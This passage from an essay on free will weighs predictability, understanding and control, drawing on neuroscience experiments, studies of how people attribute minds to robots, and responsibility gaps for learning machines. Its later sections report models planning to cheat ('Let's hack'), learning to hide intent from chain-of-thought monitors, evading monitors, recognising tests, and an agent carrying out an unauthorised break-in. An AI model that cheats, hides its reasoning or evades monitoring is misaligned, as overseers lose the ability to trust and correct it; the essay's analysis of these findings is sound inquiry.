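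However, someone could predict the painting without having to imagine it. If a detailed enough simulation of the painter produced an abstract picture, that would be a prediction, even if it surprised the people running it. Erinakis also asks whether a specialist could foresee a virus unlike any before it, which suggests that novelty makes things hard to predict whether or not they have a will. He allows that a new kind of act may become predictable once somebody has done it, so the second abstract painter might be less free than the first. Most choices that matter, such as keeping a promise, are not new.

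### Predicting from brain activity

The diner's friends predict his choice from reasons that he would also give. Predictions from brain activity might threaten his freedom more, because they could succeed without drawing on his reasons. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it. An electrical brain signal called the readiness potential began roughly half a second before the movement, but people reported that they had felt the urge to move only about a fifth of a second before it. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided to move before the person felt the urge.

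Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain*, looked for earlier signs of a decision. Fourteen volunteers lay in a scanner that tracked blood flow in the brain, and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters changed on a screen every half second, and after each press the volunteers reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A program trained on their brain activity could predict their choice up to about seven seconds before the decision time they reported. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the real lead may have been nearer ten seconds.

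The program was right about 60% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A choice between two equally likely buttons contains one bit of information. If the program was equally reliable for both, its predictions supplied

> 1 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits,

or about 3% of what an observer needed to know. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable Are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, later found that a program could do about as well from the buttons a person had already pressed, without any brain data. People are bad at behaving randomly, so part of what the scanner picked up may have been a habit of alternating or repeating.

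The volunteers also had no reason to prefer either button. The experiment shows that something in the brain can influence an arbitrary choice before the person is aware of choosing. It provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to drink, where people have reasons and may think about them for longer than ten seconds.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, questioned what the readiness potential means. In their model, the level of activity x changes over each short time Δt by

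> Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and ξ is random noise of strength c. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. The push alone is too weak to bring x to the threshold, so the noise largely determines when the person moves.

Experimenters find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. This selects stretches that end with the signal crossing the threshold, so the average rises even if nothing had been decided when the rise began. River levels recorded just before floods also rise on average, although many similar rises were not followed by floods. Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to press as fast as they could. The fastest responses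 came when the signal happened to be building up before the click, as the model predicted.

If the model is correct, the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision that people learn about later. But the model concerns when people move, so it does not explain how Soon and colleagues could predict which hand participants would use. In the model, the timing also depends largely on noise, which is no more up to the person than an unconscious decision would be.

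Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, asked whether people can still cancel a movement after its readiness potential has begun. Players earned points by pressing a button with one foot while a light was green, and lost points if they pressed it after the light turned red. A computer trained to recognise each player's readiness potential turned the light red when it detected one. Players could cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it changed later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop partway.

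An accurate forecaster in this game would therefore have predicted that the player would move unless something gave them a reason not to. The players responded to such a reason in the last second, and Fischer and Ravizza care about this kind of capacity. The experiment does not show that the cancelling was unpredictable, since someone who knew that the light would turn red could have predicted that too.

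### Centaur

Researchers have used brain scans to predict very simple choices. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, published in *Nature*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a much wider range. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The data covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling and memory tests.

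Binz and colleagues kept about a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. For each choice, it received the instructions and what the participant had done so far, then gave a probability for every possible response. The average score, for which lower is better and 0 is perfect, was 0.44. Psychologists' own models, built for particular tasks, scored 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments compared. These scores are negative natural logarithms of probability, so they correspond to typical probabilities of

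> e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64 and e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57

for the response the person actually gave. Centaur also did well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or structure. This is impressive for people it had no earlier data on, but it is a long way from certainty.

Critics doubt that Centaur explains any of these choices. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, object that it can do things no human mind can, such as repeating back more than two hundred digits, when most people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would have noticed the change, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that people had given under the original instructions.

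Centaur can thus predict a choice without showing what the person would have done if the reasons had been different. But the diner's friends know that he would order wine if he came to like it. Binz and colleagues can reply that prediction helps researchers find explanations. In one task, they used Centaur to find predictable choices that a simple model had missed. They then improved the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur, and the explanation came from the simple model.

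### If accuracy approached certainty

Suppose a successor to Centaur predicted nearly everything a woman named Ruth did for a year, including whether she would leave her job, and nobody told her the predictions, because people who hear a prediction can defy it. The five views would differ on whether her choices were free.

If free will begins where understanding ends, a predicted choice can still be free relative to people who don't understand why the prediction works. Ruth would be free relative to engineers who could only read the model's output. If they worked out why the model succeeded, she would no longer be free relative to them, though she would still be free relative to her neighbours. This would be strange, since the engineers might have discovered that she thinks carefully before she acts.

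If free will requires unpredictability in principle, then Ruth was not free in anything the model could reliably predict she would do. Under Aaronson's version of this view, she could lack freedom even if the model were much less accurate. It would only need to give reliable odds for everything she did, even if many of its individual predictions were wrong.

On the view that free will begins where outside control ends, predicting Ruth's choice does not by itself make her less free. But it could make her easier to control, because an employer who knew which offer would keep her in her job could make it. That would require the model to predict how she would respond to offers nobody had made yet, which is harder than predicting what she will do if left alone.

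List would ask whether the best explanation of Ruth's behaviour still describes her as choosing between alternatives. If the model predicts her behaviour from what she wants and believes, its success supports that explanation. If it predicts her behaviour from millions of details about her neurons, he would again have to say that a model can predict better without explaining better.

For compatibilists who look only at Ruth's capacities and history, the prediction doesn't change whether her choice was free. She left her job because her mother was ill, and she would have stayed if her mother had recovered. Source incompatibilists would treat the model's accuracy as evidence about how her decisions come about. Kane, for example, holds that she is free only if some of her hardest decisions are undetermined. If the model predicted those correctly year after year, that would be strong evidence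 that they were determined, and so evidence against her freedom, even if the model's owners had deleted every prediction unread.

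## What people respond to when they attribute free will

People judge every day whether somebody acted freely, and most of them have never heard of the five views on Ruth. The epistemic criterion began as a claim about such judgements. Turing and Minsky both thought that people stop seeing a mind or a will in a machine once they understand it. Psychologists can test claims like this by changing what people know about a thing, or what they can do to it, and then asking whether they see a mind or a will in it. The best-known experiments vary how well people can predict or control the thing. We learn much less from them about the effect of understanding it, which is what the criterion in its original form depends on.

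### Marbles and alarm clocks

Earlier studies had found that people often attribute beliefs and desires to shapes on a flat display if the shapes move in ways that a pushed object would not. Barrett and Johnson (2003), in *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, used real marbles and let only some participants control them. Participants without control more often described the marbles as if they had intentions.

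Two problems weaken this apparent evidence for the control view. First, the measure was how often people used such language, and *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) points out that participants without control may simply have had more to say. Second, someone moving a marble usually knows where it will go, so taking away control probably also took away the ability to predict its movement.

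Waytz and colleagues think that people see human-like minds in things partly because they want to predict and master their surroundings. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, malfunctions correlated at 0.34 with seeing "beliefs and desires" in the computer. But people who know little about computers may both have more trouble with them and be more ready to see a mind in them, so the later experiments kept the object the same and changed something else.

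One of the objects was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Each participant rated 30 gadgets, half of them described as unpredictable, on how far they had a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The instructions were to take these words literally. The table gives the average ratings from this experiment and three others, where 1 means "not at all":

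| What people judged | Participants | Less predictable, or paid to predict | Comparison | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets in written descriptions | 32 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1 to 7 |
| Much the same gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1 to 5 |
| A robot that answers questions | 55 | 1.87 | 1.57 and 1.26 | 1 to 5 |
| A robot on video | 63 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1 to 7 |

The first experiment does not separate prediction from control, because the unpredictable Clocky was also the one its owner couldn't program. Participants thought they would have much less control over the unpredictable gadgets (2.85 against 5.11 out of 7). Unpredictability doesn't seem to remind people of human beings, since 24 of 39 other people asked which kind of movement is more typical of a human chose predictable movement.

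In the scanner, participants rated only whether each gadget had "a mind of its own". People say this about any device that misbehaves, so a high rating may be just a figure of speech. But the unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other people's minds. This is some evidence that participants meant their ratings literally, though the region has other functions, such as processing rewards.

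### A robot that answers at random

The robot that answered questions is a better test of prediction, because nobody could control what it said. Visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask ten yes-or-no questions of what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers were random. In one version, five were yes and five were no. In the others, either eight were yes or eight were no, so someone who knew the proportions could have guessed right 80% of the time. Visitors attributed the most mind, free will and similar qualities to the evenly divided robot, but the difference was reliable only when compared with the robot that mostly said no.

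Visitors also rated how well they felt they understood Asimo's thought process. These ratings did not differ between the versions and had almost no correlation with how predictable Asimo seemed (0.04). Waytz and colleagues suggest that visitors may have taken the question to be about the software, or that understanding and predictability are different things. People can, for example, understand a coin toss without being able to predict it. If we take the ratings at face value, the less predictable robot seemed to have more of a mind even though visitors did not feel they understood it any less. That counts a little against the idea that people attribute a will to things they don't *understand*, although it rests on one question put to 55 people.

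The last row of the table is even harder to explain by ignorance. Everyone watched the same six videos of a robot, each of which ended before the robot finished its action. Some participants had to predict what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. They saw more of a mind in the robot than the others did, although both groups knew equally little about it. The researchers did not ask about free will this time. The groups differed in how much they wanted to know what would happen. Such a desire may be one reason why a user waiting for a program to fix a compiler is quick to see a mind in the program.

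In a final experiment, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They described two of these as if they were human and the other two as a detached scientist would. They then felt better able to understand and predict the humanised pair, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment did not test whether their predictions improved. But if seeing a mind in something makes people feel they understand it, the attribution reduces the feeling of ignorance that, according to the criterion, justifies it.

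In 2011 the psychologists Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner asked about free choice more directly. People felt they had chosen their actions more freely after producing a random sequence than after following a regular one. Observers also judged that animated figures chose more freely when their movements were random. The second finding is clearer evidence about predictability, because a person who follows a regular sequence has less to decide and is also easier to predict.

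Unpredictability seems to make people slightly more willing to attribute a will, but even the unpredictable gadgets in the first experiment averaged only 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### A scanner that predicts and scientists who interfere

Researchers have tried to separate prediction from control by asking people about an imaginary woman named Jill. The idea comes from Sam Harris, who used a story about a future brain scanner to persuade readers that free will is an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, turned it into an experiment. Jill wears a light cap for a month, which lets neuroscientists predict every decision she makes, including how she will vote, before she is aware of making it. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. The neuroscientists cannot alter her brain activity.

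Of the 122 students whose answers Nahmias and Thompson analysed, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 87% agreed that what she did during the experiment was up to her. Only 12% thought that people would lack free will if such technology existed. Harris would presumably have expected people to conclude that Jill isn't free.

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) compared a story of this kind with one in which the neuroscientists could also manipulate decisions. Most people attributed free will and responsibility when the scientists could only predict decisions, but not when they could manipulate them. The results were similar when the story put more emphasis on the mind being physical, and when mind readers replaced the scanner. How the predictor gets its information therefore seems to make little difference to people.

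Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, ran both stories again online and analysed the answers of 102 people. When the neuroscientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said she had chosen freely, but when the neuroscientists manipulated her into voting for somebody else, nobody said so.

They then tried a simpler story, in which Jill presses a button with her left or right hand. In both versions, scientists can predict such choices with complete accuracy and Jill uses her left hand, but in one version the scientists alter her brain activity to make her do so. Among 119 people, 97% said that Jill chose freely when the scientists only predicted her choice, and 6% said so when the scientists altered her brain activity. This is a cleaner comparison because her action is the same in both versions.

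Interference had a far larger effect on ratings of Jill's vote than unpredictability had on ratings of the gadgets. When Rose and colleagues had people rate the freedom of her vote from 1 to 7, the average fell from 5.71 to 2.47 once the scientists interfered. That drop is about ten times the difference between the predictable and unpredictable gadgets. We shouldn't take the ratio too seriously, because the two scales measured different things and most people start out believing that a voter has free will and an alarm clock doesn't. Still, correcting for these differences is very unlikely to make the effect of unpredictability the larger one.

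Whether people attributed free will also depended on the circumstances. Nahmias and Thompson cite a study by Mele in which 79% of participants denied free will to agents in a story about a drug that makes people compliant.

Neither version of Jill's story tests the effect of understanding, because a scanner can be accurate without anyone knowing why Jill votes as she does. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 330 people chosen to resemble the US population. Nahmias and Thompson report that 74% of them agreed that free will would still be possible if science had found every law behind human behaviour. Most should have disagreed if they believed that a choice can't be free once it is understood. But this was a single statement with no comparison group, and some people agree with almost anything in a survey. A better test would give two groups the same story about Jill and tell only one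 of them that the scientists can also explain exactly why she chose as she did.

### Whether people believed the story

People who call Jill free may not have accepted everything in the story about her. Rose and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people listened to a story about God answering two prayers. They later recalled that God had finished with one prayer before turning to the other, a detail that was not in the story. Yet they said elsewhere that God can do two things at once. They had filled in the detail from their ordinary idea of how a person acts.

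Rose and colleagues suspected that readers were doing the same with Jill, by assuming that she could still defeat the scanner. They asked whether she could have acted differently after the brain activity that allowed the prediction, and whether she could have done so once she became aware of what she was going to do. The table shows how many people answered yes, counting only those who called her free in the prediction story or unfree in the manipulation story:

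| Question | Vote: predicted | Vote: manipulated | Button: predicted | Button: manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the brain activity, could she have acted differently? | 69% | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| Once aware, could she have acted differently? | 81% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| Once aware, could she have changed her mind and acted differently? | 84% | 21% | 62% | 28% |

In the voting story, 60% of those who called Jill free answered yes to all three questions. The story stayed on the screen while they answered, so they hadn't forgotten the details. Rose and colleagues conclude that people were not really judging somebody whose choices are perfectly predictable. They also doubt that most people are comfortable with perfect prediction.

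Some of these answers are easier to reconcile with the story than the researchers allow. "Could have" may mean only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to. The predictions in the story are also described as completely accurate, but that doesn't mean they could not have been wrong. In Pike's example, Smith was right about Jones's trip to the beach, even though Jones could have stayed at home. A reader can likewise believe that the scientists were right about Jill every time and that she could have proved them wrong.

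The first row of the table is also a problem for their conclusion. In the button story, only 24% of those who called Jill free thought she could still have used her other hand after the brain activity. The other 76% called her free while accepting that she could not.

A further experiment, with 68 people, makes the first reply less convincing. Readers of the prediction story were asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use their right hand, and their average rating was 5.23 out of 7, a little above "somewhat agree". This is hard to read as a claim about what Jill would have done if she had wanted something else, since a different want would presumably show up as different brain activity. At least some readers seem to think that a free choice is undetermined.

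Rose and colleagues also asked 105 people to imagine that the universe was recreated exactly as it had been just before Jill decided, and to estimate the chance that she would now use her right hand. They counted any answer other than 0% or 100% as a sign of indeterminism. Of those who read the prediction story, 69% gave such an answer, but so did 48% of those who read the manipulation story. Under this rule, someone who answered 2% just to be safe also counted as an indeterminist.

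Finally, they claim that seeing Jill as free causes people to misread the story. In their statistical analysis, ratings of her freedom could account for the effect of the two versions on ratings of what it was possible for her to do, but ratings of what was possible could not account for the effect on ratings of her freedom. But everyone gave both ratings after reading the story, and the researchers did not vary either one independently. The analysis is therefore compatible with their explanation but can't show which judgement came first.

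These results weaken the case for the claim that most people intuitively find free will or responsibility compatible with determinism, which Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues call natural compatibilism in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. Someone who thinks free will requires unpredictability in principle can still say that readers call Jill free because they don't believe anybody could really predict her. The results do much less to support the idea that a person's freedom depends on what the people around her happen to foresee, because the scientists in the story foresaw everything Jill did for a month and nearly all readers still called her free.

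### Judgements about machines

People seem much less willing to attribute free will to machines. List reports that 2024 research by Astobiza on whether the public believes AI systems have free will found a broadly negative answer. The low ratings for gadgets and robots are consistent with this. Unpredictability raised those ratings a little, but something else seems to keep them low.

People may hesitate to attribute free will to machines because they doubt that machines feel anything. In 2020, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall argued that we are more likely to attribute free will to robots that look and act just like people if we think the robots actually have sensations and emotions. On this point, ordinary opinion is closer to the critique from Sharif University, in which strong free will requires emotions, than to List's view, in which free will does not require consciousness.

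It also suggests another explanation for the Reddit user's alarm at Gemini's log. The user could not explain the loop, but the loop was also full of what read like despair. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people two equally mysterious logs, one that repeats "I am a disgrace" 86 times and one that repeats the name of a missing file. If people see a mind because they lack an explanation, both logs should have that effect. I expect the log about the missing file would frighten very few people.

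### Whether the judgements are right

The Asimo experiment shows that unpredictability can lead people to attribute free will without being evidence that the attribution is correct. All three versions of the robot drew their answers at random, and they differed only in how many of the ten were yes. The average rating was higher for the robot whose answers were evenly divided, but whatever free will is, changing "yes" from eight answers in ten to five could not give a robot more of it.

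The same caution applies to Jill. Pereboom could be right that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame, even though 94% of an online sample thought she had chosen freely. The participants may never have considered his argument, and some had probably imagined a world that wasn't deterministic.

Ordinary judgements matter to anyone who claims to describe what people mean by "free will". If the term meant "not predictable by anyone around", people who had just read that scientists predicted Jill's vote should have hesitated to apply it to her. Ordinary judgements matter in a different way to Proudfoot's definition, which makes free will depend on how a machine appears to suitable observers. But the observers she specifies are educators who are teaching the machine to learn from experience, and a museum visitor who has asked a robot ten questions is hardly in that position.

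The results for manipulation are the strongest in this literature, but two views can explain them. One view is that outside control takes away freedom, so Jill was unfree because the scientists got the vote they wanted. The other is that only her own capacities matter, so she was unfree because altering her brain bypassed her judgement. These stories always combine outside control with bypassed judgement. To separate them, researchers would need a version in which the scientists know that Jill will change her vote if she learns a certain fact about a candidate, and so they tell her the fact. They would be just as sure to get the vote they wanted, but she would cast it for a reason of her own.

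## Whose ignorance counts, and where a threshold could be drawn

The neuroscientists in the story about Jill could predict her vote, but the story's readers and Jill herself could not. Anyone who bases free will on an observer's failure to predict has to specify which observer matters and how badly that observer must fail.

### Four observers and one elevator

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagines an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and keeps adjusting itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. Suppose the system had learned to keep its idle cars on another floor during a conference there, and was still doing so after the conference ended.

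The executive doesn't know why the elevator won't come. The manufacturer knows how the system learns and might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But it could not foresee this wait, because the building's traffic changed the system's settings after the sale. Specialists with all the records could probably work out what went wrong. An ideal predictor would have foreseen the wait, though perhaps only by simulating every circuit, which would explain very little.

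| Observer | Could predict the wait? | Could explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive | No | No |
| The manufacturer | No | Only in general terms |
| Specialists with all the records | Perhaps | Yes, afterwards |
| An ideal predictor | Yes | Not necessarily |

If a system has free will relative to anyone who doesn't understand it, the elevator has free will relative to the executive but not the specialists. It might even have free will relative to the ideal predictor, which predicted the wait without understanding it.

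A threshold based on what the manufacturer can predict would fall between one based on a baffled user and one based on an ideal predictor, but it is hard to keep it there. A manufacturer is many people, and perhaps none of them understands the whole system. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner either, and nobody attributes free will to airliners. So we should let the manufacturer's staff pool what they know. It is then hard to see why they shouldn't also consult outside specialists or wait for better instruments. As with the designers in the Lovelace Test, there is no obvious place to stop before the ideal predictor, so the criterion becomes the strict view.

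As with weather forecasts, how accurately an observer can predict depends on how much detail the prediction must contain. In Matthias's example, a manufacturer knows that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance. The manufacturer would be very good at predicting the average waiting time over a year, but very bad at predicting a long wait for one executive on a particular morning.

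### Awkward results and the relativist's reply

If the user's ignorance is what counts, a system can have free will just because its user is confused. A man with a high fever might be unable to understand his thermostat, and it would then have free will relative to him until the fever passed.

If whether a choice is free depends on what the best current science can explain, free will shrinks as science advances. Suppose a woman chooses to become a nurse, and a century later scientists can fully explain such choices. If we judge her by the science of her own time, she chose freely, but a great-granddaughter who makes the same choice in the same way does not. If we judge her by later science, her choice stops counting as free long after her death.

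A far superior predictor causes a similar problem. If it counts against free will only once it exists, everyone would lose their free will on the day somebody switched it on, even if it never contacted anyone. If it only has to be possible, people may never have had free will.

A relativist can accept all of this by treating "free" as a relational term, like "foreign". A Dutch woman becomes a foreigner when she lands in Tokyo, although nothing about her has changed. On this view, learning how a system works changes the observer's relation to it, so the attribution of free will changes too. The results look absurd only if we assume that free will is a property of the system alone.

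This reply is consistent, and it is harmless if it only describes when people attribute a will. But some judgements about free will have to give a single answer. A judge deciding whether a widow signed a contract freely can't rule that she signed freely relative to the notary but not relative to her sister. The relativist could propose an official observer for the court, just as the law specifies which country a person has to be foreign to. The judge would presumably want an observer who can tell a voluntary signature from one made under threat. But the court would then be choosing the observer for their knowledge, when the criterion was supposed to rest on observers' ignorance.

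### Running an agent again

Artificial agents raise a special problem for this criterion because engineers can copy them. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program then draws one using pseudo-random numbers. These numbers look random but follow from a starting number called the seed. So the output depends only on the model's weights (the numbers that training has set), its inputs and the seed:

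> output = F(weights, inputs, seed).

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, and the program picks "yes" whenever the next pseudo-random number is below 0.7. If the seed produces 0.42, the answer is "yes", and it will be "yes" every time someone reruns the model with the same three ingredients. Anyone who has them can predict the answer by running a copy first, even without knowing why the model prefers "yes". This is why Aaronson thinks digital computers lack the freedom that brains might have.

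Exact repetition can be difficult in practice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Fast chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the number of other requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Engineers can enforce a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

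An agent that uses the internet also takes in web pages, the time of day and messages from other agents. Engineers need a record of all these inputs to repeat a run, and they would need the inputs in advance to predict one. If the agent keeps learning while it works, as the elevator does, they also need an up-to-date copy of its settings. So rerunning an agent works much better for reproducing what it did than for predicting what it will do next.

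They can also show what an agent would have done if one thing had been different. Investigators of a break-in like that of July 2026 could restart an agent just before it attacked, tell it plainly that nobody had authorised the attack, and see whether it stopped. They could then vary the wording, or give it a bad reason to stop instead of a good one, which is impossible to do with a human burglar after the fact. The results would be direct evidence of how the agent responds to reasons, even if nobody understood its workings.

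A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so a rerun might reveal only how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Rose and colleagues asked people to imagine the universe starting again from the moment before a choice. Changing only an agent's random seed comes close to running that experiment. With the same seed the agent does the same thing, and with a new one it may do something else. Whether the agent "could have done otherwise" then depends on whether the seed is part of it. Abel and colleagues point out that one can count the random-number generator as part of the agent or as external to it. If the generator is part of the agent, the agent's own state determines what it does, whereas if the generator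 is external, the same agent can act in two ways, but only because something outside it affects what it does. Moving the boundary doesn't give the agent any more control.

### How much developers can read

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 this text was often surprisingly frank. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to cheat on a task wrote things like "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the text and flag the cheating. But training a model not to write such thoughts left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that year that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

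Chain-of-thought monitoring had become less reliable by September 2026. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the company found Astra more likely to disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on more complicated problems. Pachocki told reporters that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder".

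OpenAI said the findings came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it said Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. But the trend has continued, since thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

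Developers' choices account for part of the change. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The researchers attributed this partly to greater ability and partly to the models' design, the training methods and the wish to save computing time. A smaller model that writes out many steps can sometimes match a larger one that writes out few, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried about Astra's looped design, in which information passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

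If free will began at the point where an observer could no longer understand a system, Astra would have more of it relative to OpenAI than earlier models had, partly as a result of saving money on computing. Astra would even have gained free will in the tests by obeying an order to hide its reasoning.

### Whether better interpretability would remove free will or reveal it

A model's chain of thought may leave out what mattered most. Interpretability researchers try to trace the calculations inside the network instead. Matthias wrote in 2004 that nobody could look at the information stored in a neural network. Gurnee and Tegmark's findings about how models represent places and dates show that this is no longer quite true, but finding such representations is easier than explaining why a model chose one action over another.

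Suppose researchers could one day also explain why an agent made a particular choice, and they studied one that had declined to delete a user's files. They might find that it had represented both options, predicted that deletion would harm the user, and declined for that reason. Or they might find that the word "delete" had triggered a stock refusal, and that the agent had added a sentence about the user's interests afterwards. The first finding would include much of what List and the compatibilists look for. The second would show that this refusal, at least, involved no weighing of options. Neither discovery would take anything away from the agent, so only someone who defines free will by ignorance of how a choice was made has to say that the agent lost it in both cases.

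List also suggests that the demand for explanations may favour systems with something like free will. Users who ask why a system did one thing and not another want an answer in terms of its goals and options, so developers have a reason to build systems with stable goals that actually guide their behaviour. List's condition of causal control could be used to test for such goals. A model's represented goal would be controlling its actions if changing the goal reliably changed the actions to match, while changing individual low-level settings had no such orderly effect.

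The same experiment would give researchers a new way to interfere. Once they can find a goal and alter it, they are in a similar position to the neuroscientists who pressed Professor Plum's button. Altering the goal in the middle of a decision might make the agent less free, even though understanding it does not.

### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

Matthias was more interested in who should answer for machines than in whether they are free. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct each mistake, but someone who trains a neural network can only test from the outside what it has learned. If the system also learns by trial and error while in use, its maker has to let it make mistakes so that it can improve.

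In one example, Matthias imagines an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child in the family's apartment. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, although the case seems to call for blame. This is a responsibility gap, which Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much we should attribute according to our firm intuitions.

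Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to human beings, we can hold them responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame either, then no one deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

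The second half of the dilemma won't satisfy the child's parents, and by Da Silva's definition their dissatisfaction is the gap, unless Tigard can show that they are wrong to feel it. Such dissatisfaction is sometimes mistaken, as when people look for a culprit after a lightning strike. But a company designed and sold the robot dog, so the first half of the dilemma usually applies. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, say the most obvious reply to Matthias is that companies are responsible for deploying a system they knew to be "predictably unpredictable". We already hold owners responsible in this way when their dogs bite. Matthias concedes in a note that the elevator's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. His defence is that society can't do without such machines, which is more convincing for medical diagnosis than for a toy.

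Vallor and Vierkant think the argument about knowledge and control misses what is new about machines. People often don't know why they acted, and they invent reasons when asked, yet we hold them responsible, partly because doing so helps them become more responsible. This works because blame can hurt people. A machine isn't vulnerable in this way, and the people who build and run it may each play such a small part that nobody's complaint reaches them.

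A criterion based on ignorance would make this worse by rewarding makers for not looking. Suppose two companies sell the same robot dog. One studies how it learns, finds the gallop and understands it. The other skips this research to save money. If a dog from each company then caused the same accident, the second company's dog would have acted of its own free will relative to its maker, but the first company's would not. If that let the second company shift the blame to its dog, the first would be worse off for having been careful. AI developers have a similar incentive because less readable reasoning brings savings.

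The usual legal test is what a reasonable manufacturer would have found out, so that a company can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. This test again replaces the actual observer with a better-informed one, and it judges the company, not the dog. Matthias's claim that unavoidable ignorance can excuse a maker may well be right, but it does not imply that the machine was free.

### One line, a scale or several lines

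Some thresholds are sharp, such as the voting age. A citizen is no wiser just after turning 18 than just before, but voting laws require a cutoff, and anyone can check a birthday. A sharp cutoff based on an observer's ignorance would be harder to apply, because we would have to establish what somebody could have understood. The answer would also keep changing, as it did twice in the three-model example while the system stayed the same.

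List allows free will to come in degrees, because an agent can have more or fewer options and more or less control over what it does. This fits the facts better, but a single scale has to combine different kinds of ability. A chess program compares far more alternatives than a dog does, while a well-trained dog can break off a chase when its owner calls, and there is no common unit for measuring both abilities. A very high score for one ability could also hide the complete absence of another.

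Separate thresholds for separate purposes avoid the need to add anything up. In many countries, children can be criminally responsible years before they can vote, because the two require different abilities. For an artificial agent, one could ask:

- Does treating it as pursuing goals help to predict it? If so, it makes sense to deal with it as an agent.
- Does it change course when somebody gives it a good reason, and not when they give it a bad one? If so, explaining may work where repair would otherwise be necessary.
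- Can it understand moral reasons and act on them? Without this, blaming it is pointless.
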